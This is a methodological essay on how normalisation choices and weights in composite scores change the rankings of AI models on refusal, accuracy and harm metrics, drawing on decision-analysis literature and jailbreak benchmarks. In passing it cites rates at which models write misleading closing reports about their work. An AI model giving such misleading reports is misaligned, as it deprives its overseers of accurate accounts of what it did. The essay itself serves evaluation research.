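In the running example, the refusal rate runs from 0% to 100% and the harm score from 0 to 10. For accuracy, the evaluator takes the guessing score of 25% as the worst value, which leaves a range of 75 percentage points. With every preference weight set to 1, the totals are as follows.

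| | Refusal (÷ 100) | Accuracy (÷ 75) | Harm (÷ 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.077 |
| Model B | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.113 |
| Model C | 0.080 | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.197 |

When the evaluator divides by the ranges instead of the targets, Model A ranks first and Model C last, which reverses their earlier order. Harm makes up about half of Model A's total, down from 96%. The maximum harm score adds 0.95 to a total instead of 19.

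The largest possible term differs somewhat between metrics. A model that never refused would miss the target by 98 points and add 0.98, while a model that only guessed on the accuracy test would add 55/75, or 0.73. A variant of the method instead divides by the distance from the target to the worst value, so the worst result adds exactly 1 on every metric. The divisors become 98, 55 and 9.5, and the totals become 0.089, 0.135 and 0.238, in the same order.

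### Units, zero points and wording

Dividing by the target gave different rankings depending on whether the evaluator counted refusals or compliances, and on whether the harm scale started at 0 or 1. Dividing by the range removes both problems. Converting a metric to a new scale by multiplying by a and adding b turns a deviation d into ad, as before, but it also multiplies the range by a, so the factor cancels:

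ad/(a × range) = d/range

Every wording the evaluator tried with percentages therefore gives 0.077, 0.113 and 0.197, as long as they convert the best and worst values along with the scores.

The method therefore needs only an interval scale, although it cannot correct for unequal steps between harm levels. It also works with a target of zero. If the evaluator decides that no harm is acceptable and lowers the harm target from 0.5 to 0, each model's deviation grows by 0.5 and each total by 0.05, so the order of the models stays the same.

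### Where the best and worst values come from

An evaluator can take the two ends of the range from the measuring scale, from what is attainable, or from the models under comparison. The measuring scale is the easiest choice to defend, because anyone can look it up and no result can fall outside it. But a metric such as response time has no worst value on its scale, and on other metrics the scale may extend far beyond the results that models get.

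In goal programming, planners can calculate the range of attainable values for each objective because they know which plans satisfy the constraints. They find the plan that does best on one objective, ignoring the others, and repeat this for each objective. They record the results in a table with a row for each plan and a column for each objective. The best value of an objective is the one they reached when they optimised it alone. For the worst value, they can take the worst figure in its column, which comes from optimising a different objective, or they can solve the problem again in the opposite direction.

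An evaluator with a fixed list of models has no optimisation problem to solve. To optimise refusal alone, the evaluator picks the model with the highest refusal rate. In the example, Model A is best on refusal and accuracy, and Model C is best on harm. The resulting ranges are 90 to 97 for refusal, 72 to 78 for accuracy, and 0.6 to 0.9 for harm. These are the lowest and highest scores in the table, so the evaluator learns nothing from them about what lies beyond the three models.

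To be useful here, "attainable" has to refer to something outside the list. The worst end can be a result that takes no ability, such as the score from guessing. A program that complied with every request would have a refusal rate of 0%, and one that refused every request would have a refusal rate of 100% and a harm score of zero, so those ends are trivially attainable. For the best accuracy and the worst harm score, the evaluator can use the most extreme results on record.

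Suppose the best known system scores 90% on the accuracy test and no released model has scored above 3 for harm. The ranges are then 100, 65 and 3, and the totals are 0.174 for Model A, 0.168 for Model B and 0.236 for Model C. Model B is now first, and the harm range accounts for most of the change. With the other two ranges at 100 and 75, Model A leads if the harm range is wider than about 3.5, Model B if it is between 1.1 and 3.5, and Model C if it is narrower than 1.1.

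Ranges based on records are more realistic than the full scale, but they are easier to dispute. A record depends on which models people have tested, and it can be broken the following month.

### Starting from the guessing score

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open language models by their average score over several benchmarks. The first version used raw scores. For the second version, Hugging Face took the score from random guessing as the worst value on each benchmark, and rescaled the results so that random guessing earned 0 points and the maximum score earned 100 (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*).

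Replying to Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*, the leaderboard's team gave the formula:

(score − lower bound)/(upper bound − lower bound)

The lower bound is one divided by the number of answer options, so it is 0.5 for a set of murder mysteries with two options each. If a benchmark's parts have different numbers of options, each part gets its own lower bound.

Rescaling matters most when tests have different numbers of options. A model that guessed on a two-option test and a four-option test would have an average raw score of 37.5%, which looks like some ability, but an average of 0 after rescaling. In the running example, the accuracies of 78%, 76% and 72% become 0.71, 0.68 and 0.63.

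A model can also do worse than guessing, for instance by declining to answer some questions. An accuracy of 20% on a four-option test becomes −0.07. The evaluator must then either keep the negative number or replace it with zero, and should report which.

The safety test suite *aiXamine* also fixes its ranges in advance but sets zero at a different point. All its metrics run from 0 to 1, and most are the fraction of responses that pass a test, with no allowance for guessing. To measure agreement between a model's judgments and those of humans, the suite uses Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and rescales it linearly to between 0 and 1. A model whose judgments are uncorrelated with the human ones has an r of 0 and so scores 0.5. On the same scale, guessing on a four-option test would score 0.25.

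Starting r at zero instead would treat a lack of agreement as a lack of ability, as the leaderboard does for accuracy. An r of 0.8 would then score 0.8 rather than 0.9, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 would count twice as much. Neither choice is wrong, but an average of scores is hard to interpret when their zeros mean different things. In both schemes, a model's normalised score depends only on its own results, so testing another hundred models would not change it.

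### When the scale is much longer than the differences

Dividing by a fixed range can leave a metric with almost no effect on the combined score. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) mentions a grading system that formally runs from 0 to 100, but actual grades lie between 15 and 40, and 35 counts as high. After dividing by 100, a weak grade and an excellent one differ by at most a quarter of the scale.

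Safety metrics often have values close to one end of their range. When the metrics are divided by a range of 0% to 100%, the threefold difference between two Anthropic models in their rates of misleading closing reports adds only 0.004 to a total. Refusing 97.6% of harmful requests instead of 98% adds the same amount.

The harm score in the running example is less badly affected. Model A keeps first place until its harm score reaches about 1.27, nearly twice Model B's. But suppose the rubric's designers extend the scale to 100 to leave room for mass-casualty harm, which is worse than anything these models cause. Unlike a change of unit, this moves only the worst value and leaves the models' scores as they were. The harm terms shrink to 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, and Model A now keeps first place until its harm score reaches 6.4, about nine times Model B's. The harms the models actually cause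 would then have almost no effect on the ranking.

### Scoring models against one another

Taking the best and worst values from the models under comparison avoids this, because the differences between models then always fill the whole scale. On each metric, the best model scores 1, the worst scores 0 and the others fall proportionally in between. This is usually called min-max scaling, and evaluators normally apply it to the scores themselves, so higher is better. Dividing the deviations by the same ranges would rank the three example models in the same order, since none of them meets any target.

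Refusal rates in the example run from 90% to 97%, so Model B's 94% becomes (94 − 90)/7, or 0.571. Its accuracy becomes (76 − 72)/6, or 0.667, and its harm score also becomes 0.667, because 0.7 is two-thirds of the way from 0.9 to 0.6. Averaging the three columns gives Model A 0.667, Model B 0.635 and Model C 0.333.

Now suppose that a different Model D joins the table, much weaker than the one added when the evaluator was dividing by targets. It refuses 60% of harmful requests, answers 72% of the questions correctly and has a harm score of 0.9. No other model does worse on any metric.

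| | Refusal, without D | Refusal, with D | Accuracy | Harm | Mean, without D | Mean, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Model B | 0.571 | 0.919 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| Model C | 0.000 | 0.811 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.604 |
| Model D | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 0.000 |

Model B moves ahead of Model A, although neither model's results have changed. Adding Model D widens the refusal range from 7 points to 37, so Model A's three-point lead over Model B on refusal falls in value from 0.43 to 0.08. The accuracy and harm ranges stay the same because Model D only matches the existing worst values on those metrics. Adding any model with the same accuracy and harm results as Model D would put Model B first if that model refused fewer than 88% of harmful requests.

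With the fixed ranges of 100, 75 and 10, Model D would get a total of 0.527 and the other three would keep theirs.

### Rank reversal

Decision analysts call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines it as a change in the ranking after a modification that should in principle make no difference, such as adding or removing an option. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the debate about it to a series of articles in the 1980s, when Belton and Gear criticised the analytic hierarchy process in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983). In that process, people compare options two at a time, and the analyst turns the comparisons into scores.

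Belton and Gear found that adding or deleting a copy of an existing option can reverse the order of the others, according to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004). The version of the method they criticised makes the scores on each criterion sum to one, so a copy takes a share from every option, and takes the most on the criteria where the copied option is strong. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, read Belton and Gear as attributing the reversal to improper normalisation.

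Pool-range scaling has a related weakness. The ranking can change when a model joins or leaves the pool, but only if that model sets the best or worst value in some column. Adding an exact copy of a model cannot cause this because it leaves every column's best and worst values unchanged.

Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, works out what happens then. When a column's best or worst value moves, each remaining option's normalised score r becomes

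r′ = ar + b

where a is the old range divided by the new one. For refusal in the example, a is 7/37 and b is 30/37, which takes Model B from 0.571 to 0.919. Because a is always positive, two options never swap places within a column. The gaps between them shrink or grow by the factor a, and the overall order can change only because different columns have different factors.

For a plain average, two models therefore cannot swap ranks if one is at least as good as the other on every metric, and no models swap ranks if all the ranges change by the same factor. Models A and B could swap because each was better than the other on some metric and only one range changed.

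Edalatpanah tested how often this leads to a reversal, using an invented table of eight suppliers and five criteria. Deleting each supplier in turn always changed the best or worst value of at least one criterion, but five of the eight deletions left the order of the other suppliers unchanged. The other three deletions each reversed the order of two pairs. Adding a ninth supplier that was worse than all the others on every criterion reversed three pairs.

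These counts apply to Edalatpanah's scoring rule, which adjusts each score according to the supplier's overall profile. A plain weighted sum of the same normalised scores keeps its order when the ninth supplier joins, but the gap between third and fourth place falls from 0.018 to 0.004. A changed range can therefore cause a reversal, but does not always do so. Edalatpanah proves that adding or deleting an option cannot change any other option's score if the evaluator sets the ranges independently of the options.

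Costa and colleagues found a larger change in ranking in an example with ten options and four criteria. They used a method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal option, which has the best value on every criterion, and from an opposite option, which has the worst. With min-max scaling, adding an eleventh option that itself came last moved the third-placed option to first, the leader to second, and the sixth-placed option to ninth. When they fixed the best and worst values in advance, adding the option did not change the scores of the original ten.

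Some analysts think a reliable method should never produce such reversals. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) describes this view and presents software that detects several types of reversal. The view is hard to reject in a safety comparison, because Model D's refusal rate is not evidence about how Models A and B behave. One could reply that a very weak model shows how bad results can get, so a three-point gap really is small. But that is an argument for a wider refusal range, and the evaluator could have accepted it before Model D appeared.

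If a leaderboard scales by the pool range and accepts entries from anyone, Model B's developer could overtake Model A by submitting an old model with a poor refusal rate, without falsifying any results.

The opposite problem arises in very small pools. With only two models, the better one on each metric gets 1 and the other gets 0, however narrow the gap, so each model's average is the share of metrics on which it did better.

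### A composite safety score for twelve models

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, combined four measures of how twelve language models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The first is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that produce a harmful answer. The second is the share of confused replies that neither refuse nor comply. The third is the rise in the attack success rate when the same harmful request is put inside a jailbreak template. The fourth is the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and weapons-related requests. Pal scaled each measure from 0 to 100 across the twelve models, with 100 for the safest or most reliable, and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

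Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 95. As Pal points out, the best model on each input always gets 100. A composite of 100 therefore means that none of the other eleven models did better on any of the four inputs, but attacks on the model may still succeed more often than a buyer would accept. If all twelve models became twice as easy to attack, the best of them would still get 100 for attack success rate.

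The bottom of the scale depends just as much on the pool. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, has a composite of 0 because a zero on any input makes the geometric mean zero. If Pal removed it, any remaining model that was worst on an input would get a composite of 0, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Putting inputs on the same scale also doesn't reduce the overlap between them, because a correlation stays the same when either variable is shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. Across the twelve models, the attack success rate and its rise under jailbreak templates have a correlation of 0.996, so the composite effectively counts attack success twice.

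In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) measures such overlap by estimating how many uncorrelated metrics would vary in the same way as a given set. For two metrics with correlation r, the estimate is 2/(1 + r²). By this measure, Pal's two overlapping inputs amount to 1.004 metrics. Wang calculates that the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard amounted to about 1.9 metrics across all the models in the sample and 2.9 among the top half. An evaluator who normalises all six scores may therefore still be averaging only two or three distinct quantities.

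Pal offers the composite only for readers who want a single number and describes it as a way to show each model's profile, not as a calibrated metric. The scaling does little harm if readers treat the composite that way. It would do more harm if someone used a score of 78 or 91 as a threshold for deployment.

### Outliers and saturated metrics

Pool ranges also depend heavily on one or two results per column. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) compared ten models as data-science agents in four prediction competitions and scaled the results so that the best model in each setting got 1 and the worst got 0. In a competition to predict which bank customers would leave, most of the strong models had a median score between 0.92 and 0.93 in the longest runs, but one model scored only 0.813. The best score was 0.928, so the range was at least 0.115 wide, and a model with 0.920 would get at least 0.93 after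 scaling. One poor result had pushed the competitive models into the top few hundredths of the scale, where the differences between them hardly counted.

In another competition, the median errors clustered around 0.0562, with many models within a few ten-thousandths of the best. If the ten models' errors had spanned 0.0005, a difference of 0.0001 would have covered a fifth of the scale, although it is less than 0.2% of the error itself. Pinchuk notes that the scores are relative to the observed range in each setting.

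Pool-range scaling can magnify small differences on saturated safety metrics in the same way. Suppose the evaluator replaces the refusal test in the running example with an easier one of 500 prompts, on which Model A fails to refuse two, Model B three and Model C four. The refusal rates are 99.6%, 99.4% and 99.2%, each with a standard error of about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, so the whole spread is about as large as the typical random error in a single result. Pool-range scaling still gives the models 1, 0.5 and 0 on this test, and their overall means are 0.667, 0.611 and 0.333.

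If Model C refused two more of the 500 prompts when the evaluator repeated the test, it would tie with Model A on refusal, and Model B would become the worst. The means for Models A, B and C would be 0.667, 0.444 and 0.667, which would move Model C from last place to a tie for first. On a fixed range of 0% to 100%, the same two responses would change its score on that metric by 0.004.

When all the models have the same score on a metric, the range is zero and the formula is undefined. Edalatpanah drops that metric's column, because it cannot distinguish the options, and shares its weight proportionally among the others. An evaluator who does this should still report the column, because it matters for safety whether every model refuses 99.6% of harmful requests or 40%, even though neither result helps to rank them.

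### Freezing the best and worst values

An evaluator can get the contrast of a pool range without the instability by fixing the best and worst values from a named set of models on a given date. If the evaluator had fixed the ranges before Model D arrived, Models A, B and C would have stayed at 0.667, 0.635 and 0.333. The evaluator should score later entries against the same set, even if its models are no longer in use.

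Later results may fall outside the frozen range. Model D's refusal rate would become (60 − 90)/7, or −4.29, and its mean would be −1.43. A new model that refused 99% of harmful requests would get 1.29 on refusal. The evaluator can keep such scores or cut them off at 0 and 1. Keeping them preserves the size of every difference but lets one extreme metric decide the total. Cutting them off gives zero to both a model that refuses 89% of harmful requests and one that refuses 60%. Costa and colleagues also consider updating the range when a result falls outside it, but they point out that this makes rank reversal possible again.

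Their own solution is to let the decision-maker set both ends of the range. They exclude any option below a minimum acceptable level on any criterion, and they cap results at a desired level, so that doing better than desired earns no extra credit. Measuring deviation from a target has the same effect as the cap. In their ten-option example, the fourth-placed option owed its position to a score of 150 on one criterion, where the desired level was 80, and it fell to ninth once they applied the cap.

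Fixing the ends of the range makes a ranking stable but not necessarily right. Costa and colleagues kept the caps at 80 and changed the minimum levels on the four criteria from 58, 50, 5 and 41 to 20 on each. One option went from second out of ten to last of the nine that still qualified. The lower minimums widened the scales for the criteria on which it was strong, so its strengths no longer set it apart, and its weak result on the remaining criterion counted for more.

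For safety metrics, it is therefore better to base frozen values on something more durable than the first models the evaluator tested, such as the guessing score or the most harmful result a deployer could tolerate, although somebody has to decide what that result is. If the evaluator later changes any of these values, the composite needs a new version number and earlier models need new scores, because a 0.7 from the old version would no longer describe the same results as a 0.7 from the new one.

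## How the normalising constant acts as a hidden weight

With every preference weight set to 1, Model C ranked first when the evaluator divided by targets, but Model A did when the evaluator used fixed ranges instead. Only the constants differed, so they must have changed how much each metric counted.

### Effective weights

Each metric adds Wd/K to a model's total, where d is the metric's deviation, W its preference weight and K its normalising constant. The ratio W/K is the metric's effective weight. González-Pachón and Romero write the goal-programming sum this way, with a single coefficient, W/K, in front of each unwanted deviation. W and K affect the total only through this ratio, so a metric with W = 2 and K = 10 counts exactly as much as it would with W = 1 and K = 5.

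Switching from targets to ranges multiplies each effective weight by the target divided by the range.

| | Target | Fixed range | Target ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 100 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 80 | 75 | 1.07 |
| Harm | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

Refusal and accuracy have about the same weight under either method, but harm's weight falls to a twentieth of what it was. Model C's advantage over Model A on harm therefore shrinks from 0.6 to 0.03, while Model A's lead on the other two metrics combined stays at about 0.15.

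The normalising constant also acts as a hidden weight in published indices. In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues examined the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, which rescales 33 indicators between fixed minimum and maximum values. For the share of businesses using AI, the maximum was 75%, although the highest share in any country was 24%, in Denmark. When they lowered the maximum to 39%, three pairs of countries with adjacent ranks swapped places, and Denmark overtook Finland to rank first. The official weights stayed the same, but cutting the range from 75 to 39 percentage points nearly doubled the indicator's effective weight.

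### Each method can reproduce the other

Suppose one evaluator divides by targets with preference weights W, and a colleague prefers to divide by ranges. For each metric, the colleague can use a new preference weight

V = W × range/target

Each term in the colleague's total is then

Vd/range = (W × range/target) × d/range = Wd/target

Each term is unchanged, so the totals and the ranking are unchanged too. The argument also works in the other direction, with V = W × target/range, and for any other pair of nonzero constants.

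In the example, the colleague, who divides by the fixed ranges, needs weights of 1.02 for refusal, 0.94 for accuracy and 20 for harm to match the percentage totals of 0.835, 0.491 and 0.382 exactly. To get the fixed-range totals from percentages, the evaluator would use weights of 0.98, 1.07 and 0.05.

The result covers weighted sums of deviations and the rankings from weighted sums of min-max scores. Kelemen and colleagues write the equivalence as an equality between each country's weighted scores before and after the change. That equality holds if the end of the range that scores zero stays where it is. If that end moves, all the totals shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them and the ranking are still the same.

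Normalising therefore adds no information about what matters. Changing a preference weight could affect the ranking in any way that changing a normalising constant does. For instance, when Model D joined the pool and widened the refusal range from 7 points to 37, refusal lost about four-fifths of its effective weight. Model A would have stayed ahead of Model B if the evaluator had multiplied the refusal weight by 37/7, or about 5.3.

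### Exchange rates

Effective weights are hard to judge by themselves, because 2 per point of harm and 0.0125 per point of accuracy mean little to most people. Their ratio is easier to interpret. If a model's harm score rises by one point, its total rises by the effective weight of harm. To bring the total back down, its accuracy must rise by

(effective weight of harm)/(effective weight of accuracy)

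percentage points, assuming that it is still below its target. This is the exchange rate between the two metrics. Under percentages it is 2/0.0125, or 160. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the same ratio for any weighted sum and show that it is constant, so a point of harm costs the same whether the model is nearly harmless or very dangerous.

| Constant | One point of harm offsets, in accuracy | One point of harm offsets, in refusal | Ranks first |
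|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 160 points | 196 points | C |
| Fixed range | 7.5 points | 10 points | A |
| Pool range, Models A to C | 20 points | 23 points | A |
| Pool range, with Model D | 20 points | 123 points | B |

Suppose each test has 1,000 items. If one response gets the worst possible harm grade, 10 instead of 0, the mean harm score rises by 0.01. With percentages, that response counts as much as 16 wrong answers on the accuracy test, or about 20 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. With fixed ranges, it counts as much as one such request, or three-quarters of a wrong answer.

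Few evaluators would defend the fixed-range rate if a grade of 10 means something like usable instructions for killing people. The percentage rate, which counts one such response as sixteen wrong answers, is easier to defend, but sixteen may still be too few. Because the harm score is a mean, ten responses with a grade of 1 raise it by 0.01, as much as one response with a grade of 10. The percentage rate therefore counts each mildly harmful response as 1.6 wrong answers. An evaluator who finds 16 too low for the worst responses and 1.6 too high for the mildest should change the spacing of the rubric's grades, since no single rate will satisfy both objections.

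The evaluator may not need an exact figure. If a point of refusal is worth the same as a point of accuracy, Model A ranks first when the worst possible response is worth fewer than 2.5 wrong answers, Model B when it is worth between 2.5 and 8, and Model C when it is worth more than 8. A hospital and a games company could reasonably choose different models from the same table, because a wrong answer about a drug dose can do more damage than many rude replies. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) similarly concludes that people should set the weights between measures of fairness and accuracy by deliberation, because first principles are unlikely to supply them.

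A composite index implies exchange rates between its components, and these can embarrass its makers. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the 2010 version valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The main cause was a switch from averaging the components to multiplying them. The new best and worst values used to normalise the components mattered much less. The reports that published the index had contained no discussion of these rates, and one of its defenders called it "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion replied in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that every composite index has such trade-offs built in, and that the same defender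 had criticised the old index for assuming constant ones.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, tried to estimate exchange rates from the models' scores. Their leaderboard for language models combined accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. They sorted the models by accuracy, divided the change in another metric by the change in accuracy for each neighbouring pair, and averaged the absolute values of these ratios. In the running example, Models A and B differ by 0.2 points of harm and two points of accuracy, and Models B and C differ by 0.1 points of harm and four points of accuracy. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.025, which average 0.0625 points of harm per point of accuracy, so one point of harm is worth 16 points of accuracy.

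Ma and colleagues interpret this average as the rate at which developers as a group give up one quality for another. It is weak evidence of the rate a user should accept, because models A and C may differ only in their developers' data or budgets, without anyone having chosen to trade harm for accuracy. The rates also change whenever someone adds a model. Ma and colleagues present them as a starting point and let users adjust the weights, which they show is equivalent to changing the exchange rates. If a user doubles the relative weight of memory, each gigabyte saved becomes worth twice as much accuracy.

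### Keeping normalising and valuing apart

*The double role of the weight factor in the goal programming model* (Aouni, Martel and Kettani, 2004) divides the weight on each deviation into two components. "Normalization" brings the deviations to a common unit, and "valorization" expresses the decision-maker's preferences. In the notation used here, 1/K is the normalization component and W is the valorization component. Writing them separately shows which part of a coefficient is a judgement about harm and which part comes from the length of a scale. The two are still not independent, because a W that suits one K is wrong for another.

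*A Theory of Naive Weights* (Morse, 1978) had already criticised analysts who skip this step and give the highest weights to the most important goals. Suppose the evaluator believes harm matters twice as much as either of the other metrics and sets its weight to 2. Model A then ranks first on raw deviations and on fixed ranges, and Model C ranks first on percentages. Model A loses first place only if the harm weight exceeds 25 on raw deviations, or 2.8 on fixed ranges. On percentages, Model A gains first place only if the weight falls below 0.14. The effect of weighting harm twice as heavily therefore depends on which normalising constants the evaluator chooses.

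Morse went much further, doubting that goal programming was widely applicable and recommending a different method. Romero (1985) returned to the subject in a journal letter, *Naive Weighting in Non-Preemptive Goal Programming*, and *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985) aimed to identify when the method is easiest to defend in theory. Part of Morse's complaint was that the effect of the weights on a system of equations is very hard to characterise. This is a serious problem for a planner searching thousands of possible plans, because a small change in a weight can lead to a quite different plan. It is less serious for an evaluator with three finished models, who can calculate every exchange rate in a minute.

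The same error is common outside goal programming. Munda and Nardo quote OECD advice to give greater weight to the components of an index that seem more significant. They object that weights in a sum can only express trade-offs, whereas a variable's importance does not depend on how anyone measures it. In their view, most published composite indicators are inconsistent for this reason.

González-Pachón and Romero suggest taking preference weights from the pairwise comparisons of the analytic hierarchy process. These comparisons organise the judgements but do not necessarily connect them to the normalising constants. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that weights from this process are significantly less sensitive to changes in the ranges than weights from methods based on questions about specific improvements.

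### Swing weighting

Decision analysts deal with the problem by asking about specific improvements from the start. In swing weighting, people rate how much it would matter to move each metric from its worst value to its best, a change called its swing. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes a common procedure. The group gives 100 to the metric whose swing matters most, then rates the other swings against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50.

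The guidance warns against deriving weights from importance alone and gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight in the choice. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, object more strongly, saying that how much someone prefers one measure to another is an inadequately defined question and that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They add that their students say they understand this but then go back to rating importance.

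In the running example, the evaluator imagines a model with the worst result in the pool on every metric. It refuses 90% of harmful requests, answers 72% of the questions correctly and has a harm score of 0.9. If only one metric could improve to the best result in the pool, the evaluator would choose refusal, because the model would then comply with 70 fewer of every 1,000 harmful requests. The evaluator therefore rates the refusal swing 100, the harm swing 90 because it is nearly as valuable, and the accuracy swing 30. Multiplying each deviation by its metric's rating and dividing by that metric's pool range gives these totals.

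| | Swing | Rating | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% to 97% | 100 | 14.3 | 57.1 | 114.3 |
| Accuracy | 72% to 78% | 30 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Harm | 0.9 to 0.6 | 90 | 120.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Total | | | 144.3 | 137.1 | 184.3 |

Model B ranks first, although equal weights on the same ranges put Model A first. Model B's lead is narrow, and Model A would rank first again if the evaluator rated the harm swing below about 79.

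The same preferences produce different ratings on the fixed ranges, where the swings run from 0% to 100% for refusal, from 25% to 100% for accuracy and from 10 to 0 for harm. To keep the exchange rates the same, the evaluator must change the ratings to 48 for refusal, 13 for accuracy and 100 for harm. Refusal now matters less than half as much as harm, whereas it mattered more than harm on the other ranges. Without specifying the ranges, the evaluator could truthfully call either one more important.

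The evaluator can check the ratings by turning them into a choice between two models. Rating the harm swing at three times the accuracy swing means that 0.3 points of harm are worth 18 points of accuracy. A model with 78% accuracy and a harm score of 0.9 should then be as good as one with 60% accuracy and a harm score of 0.6, if they refuse equally often. If the evaluator thinks the second model would need 70% accuracy to be as good, the harm rating should be 40, which puts Model A first.

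Munda and Nardo recommend starting with trade-off comparisons, in which the evaluator adjusts one score until two alternatives seem equally good. Each comparison gives one equation for the weights, so with three metrics, two comparisons are enough to fix the ratios between all the weights. Munda and Nardo consider this the only method that gives a weighted sum theoretically consistent weights, but they admit that it is much harder than rating importance and say it cannot be used when the scores are uncertain. Evaluation results always have some random error. The evaluator can partly avoid this problem by comparing imaginary models with exact scores, though the error in the real scores will still affect the final ranking.

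### How well people adjust to ranges

In theory, if a metric's range halves, its weight should halve relative to the others. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjust their weights less than this. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) tested three ways of asking for weights and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range.

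*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on an index that is 0 when people do not adjust their weights to the ranges and 1 when they adjust fully. Two of the studies each averaged 0.34. Fischer's experiments gave 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Swing weighting therefore helps a good deal, but people still adjust too little.

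Even a partial failure to adjust the weights can change a decision. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When each criterion is scaled from worst to best, the $200 difference in price fills the whole scale, and the cheapest car wins although it is the worst, or tied for worst, on everything else. Full adjustment would reduce the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win easily. With the weights that Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

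Monat recommends using wide fixed ranges whose ends people know from experience, and letting people rate importance in the ordinary way. He doubts that swing weights belong on such scales, because the analyst would then correct for the range twice. This double correction would occur if the swings came from the pool and the divisors from the fixed ranges. In the running example, combining the ratings of 100, 30 and 90 with the fixed ranges would put Model A first, contrary to the preferences that produced those ratings. But there is no double correction if the evaluator asks about the same ranges used as divisors. Monat's advice makes sense when people have a clear idea of both ends of a scale, as they do with car prices. Few people have a clear idea of a model whose every response gets the worst possible harm grade, so an evaluator would do better to ask about smaller, realistic changes and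 convert the answers.

### Are equal weights neutral?

Many evaluators avoid these questions by giving every metric the same weight. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages its normalised metrics to avoid "favoring an individual metric". It also says that normalising does not guarantee that the metrics are fully comparable, and treats the averages as descriptive summaries.

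In the running example, the preference weights were always equal, yet Model C ranked first on targets, Model A on the full fixed ranges and Model B on ranges based on the best and worst known results. An evaluator using any of these methods could have called the weights neutral. But equal weights make a change the size of one metric's constant count as much as a change the size of another's. If the constants are 98 points of refusal, 80 points of accuracy and half a point of harm, for example, the weights are neutral only if those three amounts really do matter equally.

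Equal weights do not ensure equal influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured how strongly each variable affects existing composite indicators. They found that a variable's influence hardly ever matches its stated weight, because variables differ in spread and are often correlated.

Equal weights sometimes give a plainly bad result. Ma and colleagues rejected equal weights for their leaderboard because these would favour models that use almost no memory and run very fast but get most answers wrong. They gave half the weight to performance and divided the other half among the remaining metrics. Similarly, in the running example, a program that refused every harmful request and guessed on the accuracy test would miss only the accuracy target, by 55 points. Its percentage total would be 55/80, or 0.69, which is better than Model A's 0.835. On fixed ranges,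 the program would come last with 0.73.

The number of metrics also matters. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so those six have two-thirds of the weight. The ranking hardly depended on any single metric. When the benchmark's developers dropped each metric in turn and ranked the 13 models again, the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.974. A ranking can thus be robust even if its weights are arbitrary, particularly when some models are better than others on nearly everything, which is not the case for models A, B and C.

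*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment. Giving the accuracy test less weight than the harm score is not unfair to the test.

The best defence of equal weights is practical. They are simple to explain, whereas a buyer who sees weights of 0.37, 0.21 and 0.42 may well wonder where they came from. They also stop an evaluator from adjusting the weights after seeing the results to make a favoured model win, which a developer publishing its own safety comparison has an obvious motive to do. But equal weights prevent this manipulation only if the evaluator can't adjust the constants either. A developer could keep the weights equal and still favour Model A by dividing by the full length of the harm scale, or favour Model C by setting a strict harm target. Either choice would look like a technical detail. The defence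 works best when someone with no stake in the outcome fixes the constants before the tests begin and publishes the exchange rates that follow from them.

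## Choosing the rule that combines the normalised scores

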